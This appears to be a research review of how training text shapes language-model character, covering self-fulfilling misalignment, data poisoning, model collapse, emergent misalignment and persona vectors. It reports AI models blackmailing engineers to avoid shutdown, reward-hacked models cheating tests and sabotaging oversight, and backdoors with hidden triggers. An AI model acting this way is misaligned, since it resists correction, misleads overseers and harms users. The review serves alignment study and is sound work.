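Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on text with writing about AI removed scored worse on the dark traits than a model trained on everything. They think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance. Oddly, the lowest scores for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism came from a model whose training text included extra documents about misbehaving AI. Most of the differences disappeared after post-training. Personality scores therefore seem a poor way to tell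 whether a model has learned bad character from its training text.

### Documents about good and bad AI

People have written a lot about AI systems that deceive their makers and refuse to be switched off. A model trained on this writing might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do the same when told it is an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing aims the developers didn't intend.

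*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to earlier tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's researchers believe the source of Claude's behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026). Their technical post singles out science fiction, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). This explanation is plausible, but Claude's training text contained those stories along with everything else, so the blackmail alone can't confirm it.

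Tice and colleagues tested the idea by comparing models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove writing about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which was about 9% of the text. Two more trained on ordinary web text plus added documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other. Other AI models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, so only the comparison with the filtered model can show the effect of removing text that people wrote.

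The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The researchers based the added documents on 2,671 of these questions. They held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

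They also trained versions with the added documents included only in the last 1% of next-word training. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions used for the documents | Held-out questions | Questions used for the documents, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
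| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Bad-AI documents at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Good-AI documents at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Before post-training, text about AI clearly changed the model's answers. When the documents were spread through training, examples of good AI behaviour had a much larger effect than examples of bad behaviour. The bad examples added only 6 points, and nothing on the held-out questions, possibly because ordinary web text already contained plenty of them. But documents showing bad AI behaviour had a strong effect when they came last in training. That is a reason to worry more about continual pretraining on a narrow source than about a few bad pages in a huge corpus.

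Some of the drop from 45% with ordinary web text to 31% with filtered text may have come from the filtered model paying more attention to what the options said, rather than from the removal of a bad influence. The researchers presented each question with its two options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The ordinary model scored fairly close to that and had the strongest bias towards one position. The drop to 9% is too large to explain this way. It also held up on the textbook questions, although those had the same format and much the same themes.

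In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues added hundreds of millions of tokens of out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories barely helped compared with the targeted documents, which were based on the test's scenarios. The researchers suggest that fiction spends most of its words on plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply a story's lesson to a very different setting. The targeted documents also resembled the test. The result weakens the science fiction explanation for Claude's blackmail only slightly, since stories about murderous computers are far closer to a shutdown test than stories about Huck's companion are.

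The model picks one of two options by giving a single letter. Its answer shows what it predicts an AI would do, but not whether the model itself would carry out a deception over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their models couldn't handle more realistic tests. They also trained each version only once because of the cost, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

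### When bad text makes correction easier

Post-training in this experiment used 2.15 million example conversations, over 40 times as many as Xing and colleagues used in their largest repair attempt, followed by 270,000 preference pairs. Post-training narrowed the gaps between the models but didn't close them. Strangely, the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout its training ended up at 27%, below the 35% of the model trained on ordinary web text.

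Research on toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful writing, offers a possible explanation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early study of the problem, found a good deal of such text in the corpora that developers used for pretraining. It also found that further training could make a model less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but some prompts could still make it produce toxic text. The obvious remedy is to remove the toxic text before training.

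*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) challenges that answer. Its researchers pretrained models on different amounts of toxic text and then tried several ways of making them less toxic. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they were easier to correct. They were also better at recognising toxicity, and they represented it more separately from other concepts, which may have made it easier to suppress. The benefit probably has a limit, because too much toxic text seemed to make correction harder again.

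Tice and colleagues suggest that their bad-AI documents may have worked the same way, by giving post-training a clearer target. But the model trained on those documents at the end of its training stayed at 46%, well above the ordinary model. If bad text helps with correction, the timing apparently matters, and nobody has a good explanation yet.

Both experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the imitation claim, that more bad text always produces a worse assistant. But bad text helps only if the model is corrected afterwards, so a developer who releases a model without much post-training gets a more toxic model and no benefit.

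### Do the effects survive in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an attempt to repeat the result on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained two copies of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the good-AI documents and the other on the bad-AI documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

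On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. But on most tests of chat behaviour, the good-AI and bad-AI models did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that encourage cheating, the three models didn't differ significantly on average.

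In a blackmail scenario, one of the chat tests, the model trained on good-AI documents behaved best, but even the model trained on bad-AI documents behaved better than the one with no added documents. This fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation, under which training on more text about bad AI should have made blackmail more likely. It doesn't refute the explanation, since all three models had already trained on internet text about evil robots. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the subject of misbehaving AI more prominent to the model, which may have made good behaviour easier to learn. The company also cautions that the documents might have made its models better at recognising tests.

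Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked how easily later training can override what a model learns from documents. They invented a shipping world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. The dispatcher can follow a charter that shares work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens that included documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew, so the examples didn't show which principle was right.

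When the researchers tested the model on cases where the principles conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Similarly, a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after a few examples favoured the charter.

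The model also learned rules poorly from the documents when no later example showed them in use. After seeing examples of five of the charter's rules, the model followed two other rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The gain was smaller when the documents only described those two rules instead of showing dispatchers applying them.

The experiment used invented rules in an invented world, and the researchers ran most versions only once. Still, it suggests that text can determine what a model does where later training leaves the question open, but that a few clear examples in later training can outweigh a large amount of text. If bad habits learned from human text are as easy to override, developers can correct them with little training in any situation they think to check. The habits would be most likely to survive in situations that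 post-training never covers. However, the earlier work that Baines and colleagues review is mixed. For example, they report that Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour in unfamiliar agent tasks by training it on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning.

Poisoning means planting text where a developer is likely to collect it, in order to change how the resulting model behaves. Unlike drift, the change is deliberate, though the developer didn't choose it. Xing and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to plant harmful behaviour, including false beliefs, that persisted through post-training. That share of a modern corpus is still billions of tokens, but Tice and colleagues cite later work by Souly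 and others which found that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned samples regardless of corpus size. If that holds for the largest models, a bigger corpus gives little protection. Planted behaviour may last longer than the charter did because ordinary post-training is unlikely to contain examples that contradict it.

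## Experiments on training with model-written text

Developers such as the K2 team deliberately add model-written text to their corpora, and web crawlers also pick it up because people now publish so much of it. A model that trains on this text learns an earlier model's version of human writing, without whatever that model left out. The worry is that these losses add up over successive generations of models until their output becomes monotonous or useless.

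### How copying loses the rare cases

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, use the term model collapse for the degradation of models trained on text generated by earlier models. The models lose rare cases in the early stage, and in the late stage their output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original text.

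Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 items of a corpus, and a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly generates a new corpus of 1,000 items. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the next model trains only on the new corpus, it gives the phrase a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. A phrase that makes up one in 100 items is almost certain to appear in the new corpus.

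The narrowing is easiest to see with a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. Draw n values from it and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. Then draw n values from the new curve, fit again, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is a little too small on average:

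expected variance after t rounds = original variance × ((n − 1) / n)^t

After ten rounds, about 35% of the variance remains with n = 10 and about 90% with n = 100. Losing half the variance takes roughly 0.7n rounds, so the loss is very slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally reach the same conclusion in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024). But a huge corpus may contain only ten documents about a particular village or rare disease, and the relevant n for that topic is then ten.

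The variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 even when its estimate is corrected to be right on average, as in Shumailov and colleagues' theorem, because each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. For example, a factor equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 averages 1, but one round of each leaves only 75% of the variance. The fitted mean also wanders away from the true mean. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025) that this wandering, rather than the loss of rare cases, makes the total error in the theorem grow without limit.

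For language, Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125M, a Meta model with only 125 million weights. As in the brain rot study, they gave an already pretrained model more next-word training, first on a set of real text called wikitext2. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block, and the next model trained on those continuations. They measured each model's perplexity on real text. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next words a higher probability. The first model scored 34. Later models that saw no real text did worse but still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the damage was minor.

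Later generations of models wrote more of the text that was most probable under the first model, along with some odd sequences it would never have produced. Their output got worse but did not collapse into nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues report that in the 2023 version of these runs, perplexity rose, then fell back and settled 12.5–50% above the first model's. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. That would narrow the text even in a single round.

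### Keeping the original text

In many of these experiments, researchers discard each generation's data before training the next model, whereas developers more often keep their data and add to it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices by training chains of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on a collection of children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, error on the original stories rose with every generation. By the third generation, the output of a 125-million-weight model included the phrase "the lumber is special". When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell.

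The bell curve example shows why keeping earlier data helps. If each round adds ten new values to all the earlier ones and fits a curve to all of them, the k-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(10k²). About 85% of the variance remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% under replacement, and it never drops below about 84%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar bound for chains of linear models. Results still got worse, though more slowly, when the data grew at the same rate but was all synthetic, so the protection comes from the original text.

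However, their "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and were written at a kindergarten reading level, so they contained few rare cases to lose. In a parallel test on pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the broad variety, but the models stopped generating details such as glasses, the kind of rare feature that early collapse would remove.

Even when the error stops growing, some loss of performance can remain. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves, in a simplified setting, that mixing in real data generally doesn't restore the performance of training on real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which one group called collapse and another took as evidence that accumulation avoids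 collapse. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, thinks the catastrophic versions are unlikely under normal development practices but takes the threat to rare cases seriously. That seems right to us on the evidence so far, though most of it comes from small models.

### Realistic mixtures and the changing web

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of mixtures, with over 1,000 trained models of up to 3 billion weights. It compares ordinary web pages with web pages rephrased by a model and with "textbooks" written by a model from outlines. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Rephrased text alone gave no such advantage. Textbooks alone were notably worse than web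 pages, as was a mixture with two-thirds textbooks, but a mixture with one-third textbooks eventually did better than web pages alone.

Rephrasing keeps a human author's facts and range of topics, which may be why it did less harm. But the experiment covers only one generation, so it can't show whether small losses would build up over several.

The variety of the synthetic text also matters. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them with another model's solutions. The small model's accuracy on three mathematics tests was 40.7% before this training. It fell to 34.5% when they had requested the questions one at a time, but rose to 45.9% when they had requested five at a time, with some reasoning first and an estimated probability for each question. Developers can also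 filter synthetic data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes selecting from a large pool of candidates, having a strong labeller supply verified answers, and restarting from the same base model each round so that errors in the weights can't accumulate.

Developers have less control over the text they crawl from the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The share was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones. A developer who favours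 well-linked sites should therefore collect less AI-generated or AI-edited text.

Pew Research Center's estimate is much lower. It found strong signs of AI authorship on about 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. The two estimates probably differ partly because Visokay and colleagues include edited text and allow for pages that the detectors miss.

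Dolezal and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found no statistically significant evidence that AI-generated text had reduced the web's stylistic diversity or factual accuracy. Human pages also remain available from older crawls, so the web resembles the accumulation experiments more than the replacement ones. Nobody seems to have shown that a released model collapsed because it was trained on its predecessors' text. Individual habits, such as the goblin metaphors, do pass between production models, but they are much narrower than a general loss of rare knowledge.

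### Why raters favour familiar answers

Human ratings can narrow a model's output even if people wrote all of its training text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to typicality bias, a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. To test for this bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each answer was by the average log-probability per token that a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned to it.

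Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 percentage points when the difference in typicality between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above, or by 19 points when GLM 4.5 supplied the probabilities. Matching the answers on correctness doesn't rule out other explanations, since typical answers may also be clearer, which is a good reason to prefer them.

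To see what this does in training, add a bonus for typicality to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Put this into the formula for reward training given earlier, and for answers of equal quality the result is:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ)

Any positive α makes common answers more common. For example, a model might tell one of ten equally good jokes 19% of the time and each of the other nine 9% of the time. With α = 0.57, the value fitted with Llama's probabilities, and β = 5, it would tell the most common joke 66% of the time.

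That calculation probably overstates the effect, because *Verbalized Sampling* fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a joke of 20 tokens, the equivalent α is about 0.03, which raises the favourite's share only from 19% to 21%. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. Stronger or repeated optimisation could still produce a large effect.

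### Where models lose variety

The variety of a model's answers falls sharply in post-training. Zhang and colleagues measured this in Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion weights, using a score based on how much its answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The score was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after direct preference optimisation. But Tulu had also been trained on example answers by then, so the drop can't all be attributed to preference training.

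Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined the post-training stages of Olmo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion weights, separately. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks. The table gives changes in the variety of answers as percentages of the base model's variety.

| Version | Example answers | Preference pairs | Reward training | Variety left |
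|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (reward training only) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The biggest loss of variety came from training the Think version on example answers written by two other models. This is another harm from model-written text, and it appears after a single round. Preference pairs mattered more for Instruct, whose example answers came from a wider range of sources, but some of its pairs used GPT models as judges, so the 23 points don't measure human taste. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that found the reverse, that example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. Which stage does more harm apparently depends on the data.

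Some of the variety lost in post-training was in wrong answers, which the base model gave often. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. The trade-off between quality and variety is clearest in stories. An AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct versions to the base model in over 97% of comparisons, but their stories varied 63% less in meaning. Post-training doesn't always narrow output too far. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they should match.

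Lack of variety is easy to find in commercial models, unlike model collapse. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to continue the same poem repeatedly, both scored about 11% for variety. The companies haven't released the base models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lack of variety comes from human raters.

Models can still produce much of the variety if the user asks for it. Requesting five answers with their probabilities made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times more varied across the models Zhang and colleagues tested, but the probabilities may add little. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of jokes at 1.83 when the model told one joke per request, 2.93 when it gave a plain list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for all the possible answers worked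 about as well as asking for probabilities, or better.

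## What changes inside a model when its character shifts

A finished chatbot can still write as a pirate, a villain or a bored teenager if asked. It probably learned this in pretraining, because a model can predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument more easily if it keeps track of what sort of person is speaking. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects one of them, the helpful assistant.

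If that is right, the other characters are still in the model, and later training or an unusual conversation could bring one back. Teaching a model one bad habit might also give it other habits typical of characters with that habit.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, giving the finished model further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. On new coding requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, when a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025,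 call it emergent misalignment.

The test asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The control conditions are more informative than these rates. Training on secure code didn't produce similar behaviour, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the insecure code also didn't produce it when the user had asked for that code, for instance to teach a class about security, so the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. The same insecure code implies bad intent when someone slips it into a beginner's program, but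 not when someone writes it for a security class.

Even training on number sequences can make a model misaligned. In one experiment, researchers told a model to be evil, had it continue almost 15,000 sequences, and removed the instruction from the resulting data, which contained many numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. After training on this data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, mostly when a question had the same format as the training data. The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. A developer who tests a model without the right format or trigger could therefore miss the problem.

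In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced emergent misalignment in four open models by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice.

| Model | Narrow training data | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | about 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | about 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful advice | 23–27 |
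| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful advice | 21–27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful advice | 17–28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful advice | 25–35 |

The same open models gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time after training on good advice.

These rates depend heavily on the scoring method. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored one set of answers with several AI judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of around 5% may therefore reflect only unusual training data, but rates of 20% to 50% are much harder to dismiss.

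Gupta and colleagues raise the simpler possibility that fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its earlier safety training. The secure-code control counts against this, but unusual material might cause more forgetting than ordinary material such as secure code. Better evidence comes from models that had no safety training to forget. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained before fine-tuning. The model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a web-programming task, which made it hard to tell insecure code from malicious answers. OpenAI researchers got a clearer result with a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

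### Finding the "toxic persona"

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also examined what had changed inside the model. A model computes a new set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. A single activation rarely means anything recognisable, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few directions are in use at once, each one tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. The dictionary for GPT-4o's middle layer had 2.1 million of these directions, which researchers call features.

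To find which features mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 44 prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote. Ten features strongly affected misalignment. They worked out what these ten represented by reading the documents that activated them most.

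The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a chatbot to play someone who ignores the rules. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. These steering results show that the direction affects behaviour and isn't just a by-product of misbehaviour. But they don't show that training changed the model only through this direction, or that "toxic persona" fully describes the direction.

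Vetter and colleagues tested whether pushing any feature hard enough would make a model misbehave. In each of three models, they steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had changed most in fine-tuning. At the best setting for each feature, these produced misaligned answers 0.2% of the time or less on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features chosen for their meaning. Only a fifth of the chosen features worked at all. The most powerful one, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Because steering can push a model further than training did, it's a poor guide to how much of the trained behaviour came from a given feature.

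Wang and colleagues found the shift easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. A developer who reverses the broad change in character may therefore leave in place the narrow habit that started it.

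The feature could also work as an early warning. Models fine-tuned on a mix of good and bad examples gave misaligned answers only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, where the behavioural test detected no misalignment. Wang and colleagues note that this was a fairly easy case, because they knew which misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief.

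### Can a bad reward do the same?

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an AI grader that rewarded wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. This model too became broadly misaligned. A score contains much less information than the example answers used in fine-tuning, so the result suggests that the model already had some representation of a bad character and the reward only had to strengthen it. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or DAN, a rule-breaking persona that users had invented to get round ChatGPT's restrictions.

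Few developers would reward wrong answers on purpose, but they might mistakenly reward programs that pass their tests by cheating. The researchers tried that as well. The model still scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it deceived and sabotaged oversight more often, and the toxic persona feature became more active. Both experiments are good evidence that a faulty reward can change a model's character, but they don't show that human approval does, because no people rated the answers.

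### Bad characters from human text

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such features to the writing that might have produced them. They ran a million web pages through their models and read the ones that most strongly activated 23 features linked to misalignment. Many were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation. Others were sarcastic or cynical posts on many topics. The pages came mostly from blogs, opinion sites and fan wikis. The models' training data is secret, so these pages are a stand-in for it, and a page that activates a feature may not have helped create it.

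The researchers then cleaned up the pages, wrote a matching user request for each, and fine-tuned models on them. This didn't produce coherent misalignment. Gemma 3 reached 4.6% at most, and a third of its answers no longer made sense. But the researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, and training on those produced 10.4% misaligned answers with under 10% incoherent. The villainous content contributed to this result, since questions and answers inspired by random pages gave 4.0%.

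Wang and colleagues also got only weak results with human-written data. Their models became misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. So models probably learn the bad characters from human writing, but training on a little more of it doesn't easily turn the assistant into one of them. This may be because a set of malicious answers shows an assistant behaving badly, while a blog post about a tyrant doesn't. That would fit Tice and colleagues' experiments, where the documents that changed behaviour were about AI systems. Vetter and colleagues didn't test human-written answers in the same format, so they couldn't rule out that something about model-written phrasing made the difference.

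### How a persona vector works

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and then work out what they mean. With persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), researchers start from a trait they have already named, such as evil or sycophancy.

Take evil. The researchers write one instruction that tells the model to be malicious and another that tells it to be harmless. The model answers the same questions under both, for example what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A second model throws out answers that are incoherent or that don't show the intended behaviour. The researchers record the activations at one layer while the model writes the remaining answers, average them for each group, and subtract:

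v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

The result is a direction that researchers can use for steering, as with the toxic persona. They can also use it as a gauge, by measuring how far a new activation a points along v:

score = (a · v) / |v|²

Here a · v multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, and |v| is the length of v. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If v = (3, 4), then |v|² = 25. An activation of (6, 3) scores (18 + 12) / 25 = 1.2, while an activation of (4, −3) scores 0 because it is at right angles to v.

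In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) take this reading at the last token of each user message, which gives them a score before the model starts to answer. To check the scores, they wrote system prompts for Llama 3.1 8B that called for each of six traits, including sycophancy and toxicity, at levels from 1 to 10. The prompted level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores. In a study with 246 people, showing users a chart of these scores helped them anticipate how a chatbot would behave. But the system prompts openly asked for each trait, so the scores may be less reliable when a model drifts without being told to.

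Developers can use the same measurement to screen training data. If the answers in a dataset score higher for sycophancy than the model's own answers would, training on them is likely to make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues used this comparison to flag data that would raise sycophancy or malice, in both real user chats and artificial datasets. A developer could then remove the flagged examples, including some that look harmless to a reader.

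They also proposed preventive steering, which adds the unwanted vector to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. If the added vector already makes the model act maliciously, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to produce that behaviour. Inoculation prompting uses a similar idea with a written instruction. According to Betley and colleagues, controlling activations during training can substantially reduce emergent misalignment.

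### Which traits are easy to move

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors in checkpoints of Olmo 3. Vectors that could steer the model appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The early vectors pointed in a rather different direction from the later ones but still steered the fully post-trained assistant.

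An unfinished model can't follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers gave it a description of a malicious man called Alex and had it continue the story. An internal direction taken from that story could then make the assistant malicious. The model therefore seems to use the same direction for a trait whether it is describing somebody else or answering as itself, which is some of the best support for the idea that the assistant is one character among many.

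Training on preference pairs made Olmo harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy, which training on example answers hadn't done. This is a counterexample to the worry that preference training always encourages sycophancy, but it concerns how far researchers could push the model, not how often it flatters people when nobody is steering it.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Traits that suit a good assistant, such as being resourceful or focused on a goal, were already strong, and steering hardly changed them. It most increased exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly affects traits that depart from a model's defaults. The scale partly explains this pattern, because it stops at 100 and a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only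 five points.

The usual method couldn't extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the malicious examples. But a vector from a fine-tuned copy made the original model act more maliciously. The refusals had hidden the direction without removing it, so a safety check that relies on a model to demonstrate a trait can give false reassurance.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters instead of single traits. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultant to ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and a judge model kept those that stayed in character. The researchers averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average across all the roles from the average for the model's normal answers to get a direction called the Assistant Axis.

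In all three models, the direction along which roles differed most was close to this axis. Reviewers and consultants were near the assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were far from it. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant, it began to claim a human life, including a birth in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical prose when steered far enough. Steering pretrained-only models towards the assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. The assistant character therefore seems to be based on helpful people in the training text, with the idea of being an AI added later.

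The earlier finding that emotional and introspective chats pull models out of character came from conversations of up to 15 turns in which other AI models played the users. Where a reply falls on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on movement built up over earlier turns. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The latest message also depends on what came before it, so a conversation can still take the model further and further from its usual character as the user and the model influence each other.

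A change of subject can bring a model back to its usual assistant character. In one test, Qwen gave unethical advice when a prompt told it to play a broker of inside information. After several ordinary questions about how investing works, it was back in the assistant's usual range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

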